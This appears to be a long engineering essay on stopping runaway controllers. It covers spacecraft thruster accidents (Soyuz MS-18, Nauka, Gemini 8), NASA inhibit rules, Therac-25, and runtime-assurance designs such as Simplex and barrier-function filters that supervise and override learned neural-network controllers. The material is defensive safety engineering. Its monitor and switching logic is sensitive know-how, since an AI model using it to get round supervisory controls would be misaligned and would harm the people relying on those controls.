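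The thruster firing on Soyuz MS-18 seems to have ended when it reached a limit on total firing. The capsule had moved to a port on Nauka in late September 2021 and was due to take three people home on 17 October. On 15 October, Russian controllers ran a routine test of its thrusters. According to NASA, the test began at 5:02 am Eastern time, the thrusters kept firing after it should have ended, and the station lost attitude control at 5:13. Controllers regained it within 30 minutes.

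The station turned by 57 degrees, according to a conversation between Russian mission control and the crew that the news agency Interfax reported (*Errant Russian spacecraft thruster firing tilts space station by accident again*, 2021). Roscosmos maintained that neither the station nor its crew had been in danger (Astrospace, *Una capsula Soyuz ha provocato un altro cambio improvviso di assetto*, 2021).

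The capsule's computer apparently carried out a test that people had set up wrongly. In *Soyuz MS-18 mission to support ISS expansion lifts off*, Anatoly Zak, a journalist who specialises in the Russian space programme, cites industry sources who said mission control had sent the cosmonaut Oleg Novitsky instructions containing a procedural error. Zak does not suggest that a valve broke or a program crashed.

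The firing apparently ended because it reached a propellant limit. According to The Independent, NASA flight director Timothy Creamer told the American astronauts soon afterwards that controllers thought, without confirmation, that the thrusters had "reached their prop limit". Zak writes that the capsule's flight control system had a "time limit" for engine tests, and that it issued a cutoff command once the firing had used all the propellant allotted to the test. He does not explain how the time limit and the propellant limit were related.

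Even if both men are right about the limit, it may not have been an independent cutoff. According to Zak, the Soyuz's flight control system, which was also running the test, sent the cutoff command. That system may contain more than one computer, and the limit could be on a separate one, but neither account mentions a separate device. The case is therefore evidence that a limit inside the control system can stop a runaway, but it doesn't support the case for a cutoff outside that system.

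The Soyuz and Clementine both had a limit inside their controls. Clementine's failed because the computer that enforced it had frozen, while the Soyuz's worked because its computer was running normally and only its instructions were wrong. An internal limit is therefore a reasonable defence against bad instructions but nearly worthless if the computer crashes.

The limit also protected the capsule better than the station. The Soyuz kept the fuel it needed for landing and brought its crew home on schedule, but the fuel allotted for the test was enough to push the station out of control. To protect the station, engineers would have had to allot less fuel or stop the test as soon as the station began to turn.

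The Soyuz firing could easily have been worse, because the capsule was at the far end of Nauka, where, as Zak points out, its thrusters had even more leverage than the module's own. The burns he lists for the capsule's approach to the station in April imply a thrust of several hundred newtons, comparable to one or two of Nauka's medium thrusters. Yet the station turned only about a tenth as far as it had in July. The limit probably helped, but Zvezda and a Progress cargo ship were also pushing back, and without a record of which thrusters fired and for how long, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

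No change to the test procedure or the limit seems to be on the public record. If the cause was a mistake in one set of instructions, Roscosmos may have just corrected them.

### What each stop depended on

A thruster cutoff works when it does not depend on the part that has failed. A hardware watchdog might have saved Clementine's propellant, but it would not have helped Gemini 8, because that spacecraft's control electronics were working.

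Nauka's failure may have been similar to the Soyuz failure. If Sergei Krikalev was right that Nauka's control system was running as though the module had not docked, a basic watchdog would have detected no fault in the program and would not have intervened. A propellant limit inside the control system might have ended the firing sooner, but only if somebody had set it for a docked module. A cutoff that the station's crew or ground controllers could operate would have worked even if nobody had anticipated the cause.

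Four accidents can show how thrusters end up firing when they should stop, but not how often this happens or how often a cutoff would help. People write about these cases because the thrusters kept firing. Mars Pathfinder's software also hung, and its watchdog rescued it, as Ganssle notes, but inquiries seldom follow when a protection works. In another runaway, controllers happened to check on LCROSS, a NASA probe sent to the Moon in 2009, for an early-morning activity and found it burning through its propellant. They stopped the thrusters by resetting a motion sensor that had flagged a fault, according to NASA (2013).

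Existing lists of failures do not give a rate either. The Aerospace Corporation lists 19 failures of US government satellites launched between 1990 and 2006, and Clementine's is the only one it blames on a frozen computer. That suggests the problem is uncommon among total losses, but the list omits spacecraft that survived, such as NEAR, and does not count the satellites that worked. A fair tally would also include failures that protective systems caused, such as the loss of the Japanese satellite Hitomi in 2016.

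| Spacecraft | Cause | What ended the firing | Was the stop independent of the controller? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 8, 1966 | Short circuit in a thruster's coils or wiring | Crew opened circuit breakers almost 18 minutes after the first firing | Yes, but it relied on the crew finding the fault | Spin of 300 degrees a second; crew safe; mission cut short |
| Clementine, 1994 | Frozen computer | Propellant ran out, or nearly; a hardware reset closed the valves | The software time-out was not; the reset was, but came too late | Spin of 80 revolutions a minute; asteroid visit lost |
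| Nauka, July 2021 | Mistaken command to fire; officials disagree on why | Unknown; probably lack of propellant | No stop was within reach | Station turned 540 degrees; no reported damage |
| Soyuz MS-18, October 2021 | Reported error in the test instructions | Reportedly a preset propellant limit | Apparently not; the limit was in the capsule's own control system | Station turned 57 degrees; landing fuel intact |

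## The case for an independent hardware cutoff

The main argument for a separate cutoff is that engineers can check it completely, which nobody can do for a complex controller. For example, a relay could cut power to a module's thruster valves if the module is docked, a thruster is firing, and the firing has lasted longer than a set time. Each condition is either true or false, so there are eight combinations, and the relay should cut power in only one. A technician can test all eight in an afternoon and repeat the tests in heat, in cold and after vibration. The small attitude-control network described earlier has about 5 × 10²¹ possible inputs, and for many of them engineers would struggle to say what the right output is.

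The relay also works regardless of why the controller makes an error. Russian officials variously blamed the Nauka firing on a software failure, an operator's oversight and a control system that behaved as if the module were still in free flight. The relay would have opened in all three cases because it responds only to the firing itself. Its designers therefore don't have to predict how the controller will go wrong, which is hard for conventional software and harder for a learned controller, whose mistakes may not resemble any known fault.

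A third advantage, mostly for learned controllers, is that retraining the network does not change the relay, so tests of the relay stay valid as long as the machine around it stays the same. Tests of the old network are weak evidence about the new one, because retraining changes thousands or billions of parameters at once.

Complete testing shows that the relay follows its rule, but the rule may still be wrong for a situation its designers did not think of. The relay also cannot close a valve that has jammed open.

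The cutoff also has to work when it is needed. A relay that has stayed closed for years can weld shut without anyone noticing. If such faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and technicians test the relay every T hours, the chance that it fails when needed is about λT/2. With one fault per million hours, yearly testing gives a 0.4 percent chance of failure and monthly testing gives 0.04 percent. Even a simple device needs maintenance, but engineers can estimate how much.

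### How the number of inhibits grows with the hazard

SSP 51721, NASA's 2019 safety document for the International Space Station, sorts hazards by the worst harm they could do. For each level of harm, it sets how many failures a design must survive, and therefore how many separate protections the hazard needs.

| Severity | Worst outcome | What the design must survive | Controls needed |
|---|---|---|---|
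| Marginal | Minor injury, or loss of equipment that creates no worse hazard | No set number of failures | No set number |
| Critical | Injury that needs another person's medical help, or loss of a module the station can survive without | Any one failure or operator error | 2 |
| Catastrophic | Death or disabling injury, or loss of the station or a crew vehicle | Any two failures, any two operator errors, or one of each | 3 |

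A system needs one more control than the number of failures it must tolerate, because each failure can remove one control. This works only if the controls are independent. For some items, such as pressure vessels and structures, a spare is impractical, so NASA accepts generous strength margins and close inspection instead.

Section 4.12 of the document classes the premature firing of a propulsion system too close to the station as a catastrophic hazard, with a minimum safe distance that grows with the total thrust. It requires hardware to "prevent catastrophic consequences due to uncontrolled thrusting". In addition to the valves in series described earlier, it requires that the failure of one electrical inhibit open no more than one of those valves. An appendix calls for at least three electrical inhibits while the craft is within the minimum distance. The crew or the ground must monitor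 at least two of them, and one of the monitors must cover the isolation valve.

Suppose switch A powers the isolation valve, while switches B and C sit in series on the line to the thruster valve. If A fails closed, the isolation valve opens but the thruster valve stays shut. If B also fails closed, C still blocks the current, so the thruster fires only when all three have failed.

The three switches no longer count as three separate inhibits if one device can operate them all. NASA's clause on timers counts a timer as only one control, because many ordinary faults can start it early. If a single timer releases three inhibits, those three count as one. The same reasoning applies to a computer program that can close A, B and C.

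For computers that can reach hazard controls, the 2019 document refers to NASA's *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (1995), which sets minimum requirements for computer control on the station. According to the 2019 document, no single command may cause a hazard, or weaken a control while the hazard exists. A block of chained commands from a ground control centre may remove no more than one inhibit.

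According to Vladimir Solovyov, a single mistaken command set off Nauka's thrusters. If he was right, this was the kind of failure this rule is meant to prevent. But the module's wiring diagrams are not public, so Nauka may have had three proper inhibits that somebody left open after docking.

Under the rules, how quickly someone must learn that an inhibit has been lost depends on the time to effect, which is the time between the loss and the resulting harm. If that is longer than 90 minutes, a check about once per orbit is enough, but a failure that needs an immediate response also needs immediate monitoring. The station lost attitude control eight minutes after the first warning about Nauka, and the next Russian ground pass was 70 minutes away, so monitoring through ground passes alone would have been far too slow.

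Three closed inhibits suit a thruster that should never fire while docked, but some thrusters need to. Zvezda and a Progress cargo ship fired theirs to counter Nauka's, and Nauka was meant to control the station's roll later. NASA has a category for systems that are dangerous only outside preset limits and must shut down when they cross them. A working thruster on a docked module probably belongs in that category, so it needs a limit on its firing rather than a permanent lock.

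### Whether the rules bound Nauka

It is unclear how far these rules applied to a Russian module, though some passages of SSP 51721 suggest that they did. Section 4.12 covers every vehicle that docks with the station, crewed or uncrewed. Another section applies all the requirements to modules that join the station after its assembly is complete and share its air. NASA is responsible for the safety of the station as a whole, and the approval page has a signature block marked RSCE, which presumably stands for RSC Energia, the main contractor for Nauka.

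Other passages suggest the opposite. The preface applies the document to new contracts and internal work, and to existing contracts only through contract changes. The document dates from September 2019, less than two years before Nauka flew and long after engineers had settled the module's design. Each international partner certifies its own hardware, and in some cases NASA has agreed to accept a partner's internal safety process if it meets or exceeds NASA's standard. Equipment for the Russian segment must also follow Russian and joint documents. It is also unclear from the text whether Nauka counted as a late addition or as a delayed part of the original assembly.

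Even if the rule was binding, Nauka could have had an exception. When hardware falls short, its provider can file a non-compliance report, and the station programme can formally accept the extra risk. If there was such a report for Nauka, it would answer James Oberg's question about who approved the docking, but neither agency appears to have published one. It is therefore safer to say that NASA already had a written rule against a docked craft firing on one mistaken command, and that the planners either did not apply it to this module or applied it in a way that failed. It would be wrong to go further and say that Nauka broke NASA's rules.

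### What NASA's 2026 standard adds

NASA's newer rules for crewed spacecraft are in JSC-67723, a propulsion standard it issued in April 2025 and revised in June 2026. Hurlbert and Albright, the two engineers who prepared the standard, presented the first version to industry in *Lessons Learned and Gaps in Standards Related to Controlling Catastrophic Hazards* (2025). They marked each requirement S for an existing standard, SC for an existing standard that needs clarifying, or G for a gap in existing standards.

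Every requirement in the sections on propellant isolation, fault detection and power switching is marked G, including the rule on two power switches in series, for which NASA cites the thruster that stuck on during the Gemini programme. Gemini 8 flew in 1966, nearly sixty years before the lesson was included in a general standard. Hurlbert and Albright note that until then, many such requirements existed only in the documents of individual programmes such as the Shuttle, where the next programme could easily miss them.

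The rule on mechanical barriers described earlier is in section 3.9.5, on propellant isolation, which mainly addresses leaks. The two barriers it requires on a docked craft would help against a runaway thruster only if no single fault or program could open both. Section 3.9.5 does not specify who or what may command the valves, so that protection has to come from the power-switching rule in section 3.17.3.

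The switching rule protects against one fault, while the station document requires three inhibits and so protects against two. The one-fault standard follows NASA's general rule that crewed spacecraft must tolerate a single failure that could lead to catastrophe. A craft bound for the station would presumably have to meet the two-fault standard as well.

The rule also rests on NASA's debatable assumption that a short circuit to the spacecraft's frame is credible but a short to a live power wire is not. The Shuttle study described earlier treated that second kind of short, from a heater circuit, as a concern. If the short occurs downstream of both switches, current reaches the valve without passing through either. Careful wire routing can make this unlikely, but a designer who relies on the two switches should also check the wiring.

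Section 3.16.1 requires a propulsion system to detect dangerous faults, alert the crew and send enough data to the ground. On the day of the Nauka firing, people instead had to infer the fault from the station's motion and pictures of the thrusters.

The section also calls for direct measurement of anything that controls a catastrophic hazard. To know whether a valve is open, engineers should put the sensor on the valve's shaft, not on the motor that turns it. NASA gives the example of a Shuttle propellant valve in which the key joining the motor to the shaft sheared, leaving the launch team unsure of the valve's position. On Gemini 8, telemetry similarly showed thruster 8 as on while it was producing almost no thrust.

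The revision seems to have relaxed one requirement. According to Hurlbert and Albright's summary, the 2025 version required instruments that control a catastrophic hazard to be of different kinds or to be confirmed by secondary evidence. The 2026 text allows two of the same kind and describes different kinds only as ideal, although identical sensors can share a design flaw. Compliance is mandatory according to the standard's cover, but a programme can adjust individual requirements with the approval of NASA's technical authority, or use another design that serves the same purpose if tests or inspections support it.

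### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The best-known case on the ground for hardware cutoffs is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

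The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron current roughly a hundred times stronger into a metal target. A rotating turntable placed the right equipment in the beam's path. If the machine used the stronger current with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam would reach the patient directly.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off in that situation. On the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software for this protection and did not duplicate the hardware. Because of one error in the code, part of the program missed a correction to a treatment entry if the operator made it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. In a second error, a one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program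 skip its check of the turntable.

The Therac-20 contained the first error too. A physicist in Chicago found that the error tripped breakers and blew fuses when students used the machine, but it caused no patient overdoses. Few accidents allow a comparison this close to a controlled experiment, with the same error in two machines and hardware protection in only one. The comparison is imperfect because the machines differed in other ways and hospitals used them differently.

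AECL's first repair shows why it helps to have protection that works whatever the cause of a fault. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, the company could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the switch and the related software and claimed this had improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but the overdoses continued. The final set of repairs included an independent hardware circuit that shut the beam off after a single bad pulse.

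Besides the missing interlocks, Leveson and Turner criticised the software engineering, the slow response to complaints and a risk analysis that gave tiny probabilities to computer errors without good grounds. The older machine had interlocks, but they hid the software error. People saw blown fuses as a nuisance, and AECL carried the faulty code into a machine without the same protection. A cutoff should therefore record every trip, and somebody should investigate each one.

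### Taking the torque out of a motor

Independent cutoffs are a standard component in factories. An electric drive turns a motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise pattern, which produces a rotating magnetic field. A function called safe torque off blocks the signals to those transistors, usually through two separate channels. Without those signals, the drive cannot produce a rotating field, so the motor cannot keep turning under power, whatever the robot's controller commands. Even a transistor that has failed and stays on can at most jerk a permanent-magnet motor through part of a turn.

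This protection is more elegant than a relay that cuts the supply, because the hazardous function needs continuous, correctly timed switching, so most random faults in the drive stop the motor. A thruster valve doesn't need such switching, since any steady current of the right size opens it.

Sometimes it's better to slow a machine under power than to cut the torque immediately. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 cuts power immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically. Category 1 uses power to slow the machine and cuts it once the machine has stopped. Category 2 slows the machine under control but leaves the motor powered, so an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

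A fast robot arm often stops in a shorter distance under category 1, but the braking relies on the drive, which may be the faulty part. A common solution is to start a separate timer when braking begins. If the drive has not stopped the arm within, say, half a second, the timer triggers safe torque off. Any arm that holds a weight also needs a spring-loaded brake, because the weight would fall once the motor lost torque.

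### Learned components in standards and European law

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that covers systems meant to prevent harm, such as the circuit behind an emergency stop. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, grades these systems from level 1 to level 4, with stricter requirements at each level. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above. That edition predates the rise of modern neural networks and offers little guidance to an engineer who wants to use a neural network elsewhere in the machine.

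ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a later report from the international standards bodies, is more detailed. It sorts AI components by how directly they affect safety and how well existing safety methods can deal with the technology. They range from components that engineers can assess much like ordinary software to those for which no known set of methods gives enough assurance. For technology that is hard to assess, the report describes designs in which a conventional system supervises the learned one and can limit or override it. The report is guidance and sets no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to set them.

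The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, goes further in one respect. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning before they are sold. The same requirement covers machines with such a system built in, where the system performs a safety function. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and until then manufacturers work under the Machinery Directive of 2006.

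The regulation also prohibits control systems from making autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour act beyond their defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct these machines at all times. Most machines still need an emergency stop, which has to work in every operating mode and may back up other protections but not replace them.

This creates an incentive to install a separate hardware cutoff, though it does not require one for every learned controller. If a neural network steers a robot while a conventional circuit performs the safety function, the network does not need the outside assessment required for learned safety functions. The manufacturer then has to show that the conventional circuit is enough, which is a much more familiar task. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the requirement covers networks whose training ended before sale, since they no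 longer change and so are arguably not evolving.

### What a firing limit would have done to Nauka

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much a cutoff could have helped. Assume that Nauka's thrusters, less the opposition from the rest of the station, produced a constant angular acceleration that brought the station to 0.56 degrees a second in 15 minutes. Then

α = 0.56 / 900 ≈ 0.00062 degrees per second squared

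and the angle after t seconds of firing is ½αt². Over the full 900 seconds, that comes to about 250 degrees. The rest of the 540 degrees came after the thrusters had stopped, while the station was still turning. If a cutoff had ended the firing after 60 seconds, the station would have turned by only 1.1 degrees. The time is 15 times shorter, and the angle is 225 times smaller.

At 1.1 degrees, the station would still have been turning at about 2 degrees a minute. The earlier estimate of its moment of inertia gives an angular momentum of around 57,000 newton metre seconds at that rate. The four gyroscopes can store only roughly 19,000 between them, so the station would still have needed its thrusters to stop the turn, but this would have been a small correction rather than an hour-long emergency.

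Assuming constant acceleration probably makes the cutoff look more effective than it would have been. Zvezda and the Progress were not yet pushing back in the first minute, so the acceleration may have been higher at the start. A single 392-newton thruster firing steadily and unopposed, 20 metres from the centre, would have turned the station by about 9 degrees in 60 seconds, still a small fraction of the actual rotation. Judging by the NEAR accident, the limit would also have to cover the total firing time of all the thrusters.

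But Nauka sometimes had to fire for much longer, including a 250-second burn on its way to the station. A 60-second limit would have stopped that burn with three quarters of it left, and might have made the mission fail. Raising the limit to 250 seconds for the whole flight would have let the docked station turn by 19 degrees under the first assumption and 160 degrees under the second.

No single limit works for both phases, so the limit has to depend on whether the module is docked. The cutoff needs a reliable source for that information other than the flight computer, because by Sergei Krikalev's account the computer's control system was behaving as if the module had not docked.

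### Three ways to know when a docked thruster should be off

With a docking-contact switch, the closing latches would press contacts that cut power to the thruster valves directly, without going through the flight computer. The switch should respond to closed latches rather than first touch, because a module that bounces off still needs its thrusters to back away. Nauka had been firmly attached for three hours when its thrusters fired, so a working switch would have prevented the firing.

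The worst failure of this switch would be to signal that the module is docked while it is still approaching, which would cut off its thrusters metres from the station. Three contacts with a two-out-of-three vote would make this less likely, provided that ice or a bent part could not affect two at once. The crew or the ground would also need a way to restore power for undocking and for any later use of the thrusters to control the station's roll. NASA already applies the reverse of this idea to small satellites released from the station, where any timer that removes a satellite's inhibits may start only after the satellite has completely separated.

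A cutoff based on a propellant budget would measure how much propellant has left the tanks and close the isolation valve when the allowance runs out. One medium thruster uses about 8 kilograms in 60 seconds. Nauka's free-flight allowance had to be far larger, since the ground simulation of its fly-around and docking used 149 kilograms. A person or a device therefore has to switch to a smaller allowance after docking. If the switch is a step in a procedure, people can forget it, which is roughly the kind of mistake Dmitry Rogozin suspected.

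Propellant is hard to measure in weightlessness because the liquid floats around the tank. The cheapest method is to add up the time the thrusters have fired. Hurlbert and Albright list a requirement that spacecraft using only this method have another way to detect leaks and poor engine performance. A propellant budget has the same weakness if it counts commands to open a valve, because it will miss propellant flowing through a valve that is stuck open. It therefore needs a flow meter or a sensor on the valve itself. A budget also limits fuel loss more directly than it limits rotation, as the Soyuz MS-18 firing showed.

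A crew-operated power cut would rely on the crew to notice the rotation, work out which vehicle was causing it and throw the right switch. The switch would need a wire through the docking port or a radio link, because the hatch to Nauka was still shut. In its clause on timers, NASA requires that the crew be able to send any radio command used to make hardware safe, but only ground stations in Russia could send commands to Nauka.

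If the crew had taken three minutes to respond, the station would have turned 10 degrees under the first assumption and 83 degrees under the second. Even a response that slow would have been better than waiting for the thrusters to stop by themselves. The main risk is cutting power to the wrong vehicle, as the Gemini 8 crew might have done when they first suspected the Agena. Disabling Zvezda's thrusters by mistake would have removed the station's main defence against the rotation.

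| Cutoff | What it needs to sense | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Docking-contact switch | Closed latches | Contacts that stick or freeze; power restored by mistake |
| Propellant budget | Propellant used, and whether the module is docked | Poor measurement; an allowance that nobody reduced after docking |
| Crew-operated power cut | Nothing itself; the crew must identify the firing vehicle | Late or mistaken diagnosis; a broken command path |

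NASA's order of preference for reducing hazards puts automatic safety devices above warnings, and warnings above procedures that people carry out. On that basis, the docking switch should be the first protection for a module like Nauka. The crew's power cut is a good second, because it needs no sensor and would still work if the contacts had stuck. The propellant budget is the weakest of the three for protecting the station, because it depends on a good measurement as well as on knowing that the module has docked. It would still be useful in free flight, where the main danger is an empty tank.

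## The case for switching to a simpler controller

A cutoff can stop a thruster, but it leaves the machine moving. Gemini 8's crew needed a second set of thrusters to end their spin for this reason. For an aircraft in a dive or a car in traffic, no controller may be worse than a bad one. Supporters of runtime assurance therefore want the protective layer to take over steering.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes this layer as a filter between the controller and the machine. The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. It uses only the command and the machine's measured motion, so the main controller can be a neural network, an ordinary program or a human pilot. For the same reason, engineers don't have to verify the filter again each time they retrain the network, an advantage it shares with a relay.

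### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex. *Evolving dependable real-time systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) presented it as a way to put new components into a running system even though some would contain bugs. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, later called the general idea "using simplicity to control complexity". His student Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

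*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified component lets it rearrange the list but not add or change items, then checks in a single pass that the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct.

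Steering is harder than sorting because there is usually no quick way to check that a command is right. Sha's solution is a weaker test. A doubtful command does no lasting harm if, after the machine has carried it out, a simpler controller could still recover. A Simplex system applies that test many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its angle and rate of turn.
2. The main controller computes a command. Engineers assume nothing about how good it is.
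3. A monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by following that command for one cycle.
4. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from the predicted state, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.
5. The main controller gets control back as soon as its commands pass the test again, or, in more cautious designs, after a fixed time or when a person agrees.

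If the machine starts in a state from which the backup can save it, and every accepted command leads to another such state, the backup can always save it. This reasoning holds for any main controller, including one that is trying to cause a crash, but it requires the sensors, the prediction, the backup and the switch all to work.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Boeing wrote the normal flight control program specifically for the 777 and based a secondary one on the control laws of the 747, which airlines had relied on for over 25 years. Under the normal program, the 777 should stay within the range of conditions that the older, simpler laws can handle.

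The backup has to be simple as well as different. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a summary of Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, explains that splitting a development budget between several different versions of a program can make a system either more or less reliable. The most important thing is to have one simple, dependable core that can keep the critical functions running. This suggests that a second neural network would make a poor backup for a learned controller, even with a different design and different training data.

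### States from which the backup can recover

A machine can be within all its safety limits and still be unable to avoid an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

Engineers therefore work with two sets of states. Admissible states meet every safety limit at this moment. Recoverable states are a smaller set within the admissible ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines them as states from which the backup controller can guarantee that all later states will also be recoverable. The set depends on both the backup controller and the machine. For example, a car with better brakes has more recoverable states.

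The switch has to happen before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because it could cross that edge between the monitor's checks. A common method is to shrink the set by a margin equal to the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

For a simple machine, engineers can work out the recoverable set in advance and write it as a formula. For a complicated one this is often impossible, and the known methods may find only a small part of the set, which makes the backup interrupt far more often than it needs to. Engineers can instead have the system simulate the backup's escape manoeuvre during operation, starting from the predicted next state. The simulated path must stay within the limits and end somewhere the machine can safely remain, such as a standstill for a car, a circling path for an aeroplane, or an orbit clear of its neighbour for a spacecraft.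 Small errors in the measurements and the model add up as the simulated escape gets longer.

Simulation also changes what engineers have to verify. If a checked escape path is always in memory, they can leave the backup controller unverified, because the machine follows the last path that passed the check whenever the controller fails to find a new safe one. They need to verify the part that checks the paths instead.

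Describing the set well is still a research problem. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this description is the constraint on a safe switching rule. It covers designs with several candidate backups, where the system assembles safe regions during operation from regions that engineers identified beforehand.

### When to start braking

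A spacecraft that turns about one axis shows the calculation in full. Let θ be its angle away from the intended direction, ω its rate of turn away from that direction, and a the angular acceleration the backup can apply as a brake. From rate ω, the craft turns through a further ω²/2a before it stops, by the same formula that gives a car's braking distance. If the craft must never exceed an angle θ_max, the backup has to take over when

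θ + ω²/2a = θ_max

A craft turning at 0.5 degrees a second, with a braking acceleration of 0.005 degrees per second squared, turns another 0.25 / 0.01 = 25 degrees before it stops, which takes 100 seconds. The space station's figures were similar. It reached 0.56 degrees a second, and one of Nauka's medium thrusters could brake it at about 0.005 degrees per second squared. With a limit of 30 degrees, the backup has to start braking at 5 degrees. If the monitor waited until 29 degrees, the craft would stop at 54.

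The rate matters more than the angle because the stopping angle grows with the square of the rate. At 1 degree a second the craft needs 100 degrees to stop, so intervening at any angle between zero and 30 degrees would be too late. The highest recoverable rate at zero angle is √(2 × 0.005 × 30), or about 0.55 degrees a second. A cutoff based on angle alone would not detect that the craft was turning too fast to recover.

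The same formula gives the margin for late checking. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the main controller is pushing the wrong way as hard as the brake can push back. In that second, the craft turns half a degree and its stopping angle grows by another half a degree, so the monitor should switch at about 4 degrees instead of 5.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex switches all at once, which can be rough. A car whose only intervention was full braking would be unpleasant to ride in, and a machine that hovers near the boundary may flip rapidly between controllers and wear out its actuators. A gentler method uses a control barrier function. This is a number h that measures how much room for recovery remains. It is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its edge. For the spacecraft, an obvious choice is

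h = θ_max − θ − ω²/2a

The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The less room is left, the more slowly h may shrink. In the worst case h falls like e^(−αt), which gets closer and closer to zero but never reaches it, so the craft stays recoverable.

If u is the commanded angular acceleration, with positive values speeding up the turn, the rate of change works out as dh/dt = −ω(1 + u/a). The condition then becomes a ceiling on the command:

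u ≤ a(αh/ω − 1)

With α at 0.1 per second and the craft turning at 0.5 degrees a second, as before, the ceiling depends on the angle:

| Angle (degrees) | h (degrees) | Highest acceleration allowed (degrees per second squared) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0, so no further speeding up |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.0025, half braking |
| 5 | 0 | −0.005, full braking |

Suppose that at 2.5 degrees a neural network outputs an acceleration of +0.003. The filter makes the smallest correction that meets the condition, sending −0.0025 instead. If the network had output −0.004, it would already have been braking harder than the condition required, and the filter would have left the command unchanged. A machine with several actuators has many safe commands, so at each cycle its computer finds the one that minimises the squared difference ‖u − u_desired‖² while meeting the condition. This is a quadratic program,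 which computers can solve quickly.

Engineers have to choose an h whose rate of change depends on u. The rate of change of the simpler h = 30 − θ is −ω, which doesn't contain u. A thruster changes the rate of turn first and the angle only later, so this h gives the filter nothing to adjust. Engineers also have to show that the actuators are strong enough to meet the condition from every state in the set. An on-off thruster cannot deliver half braking directly, so the craft would have to approximate it with pulses.

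Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on essentially this problem. Both kept the craft safe, and the barrier filter kept it slightly further from the limit. A larger α lets the filter intervene later and more sharply, while a smaller α spreads the correction over more time.

The Robotarium, a laboratory with a 12-by-14-foot arena of small wheeled robots, lets people anywhere submit code to drive them. It runs the code without checking it, and a filter based on barrier functions changes the commands just enough to prevent collisions. This is good evidence that the method can work with arbitrary controllers. However, the robots are slow, simple to model and precisely tracked by cameras, and few machines outside a laboratory meet all three conditions.

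### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The strongest evidence from real emergencies comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16s in late 2014. The pilot is the main controller. The system combines the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map and keeps simulating one escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If the simulated path, plus a buffer, touches the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant, and pilots can override it.

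In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled up harder.

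Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The true failure rate is therefore probably below about 1 in 560, if the tests resembled real emergencies. Hobbs and colleagues put the system's reliability at 98 percent, but that figure presumably measures something broader, such as how often the system is available.

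AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the latest confirmed case in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's count has since reached 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system and have an interest in its success, and nobody can be certain that each pilot would otherwise have died. But most of the saves are probably real, because flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths, and an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is unlikely to survive without help. The system's drawbacks are harder to judge, since neither count includes the number of unnecessary recoveries.

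The record has evidently convinced other forces. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting the system to two of its jets. Israel will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

The designers' priorities help explain why pilots accepted it. Their requirements, in order, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system could prevent collisions only if pilots left it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead them to switch it off. To find the right moment to act, a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers concluded that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not annoy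 anyone, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The system also stays off during landing and refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident.

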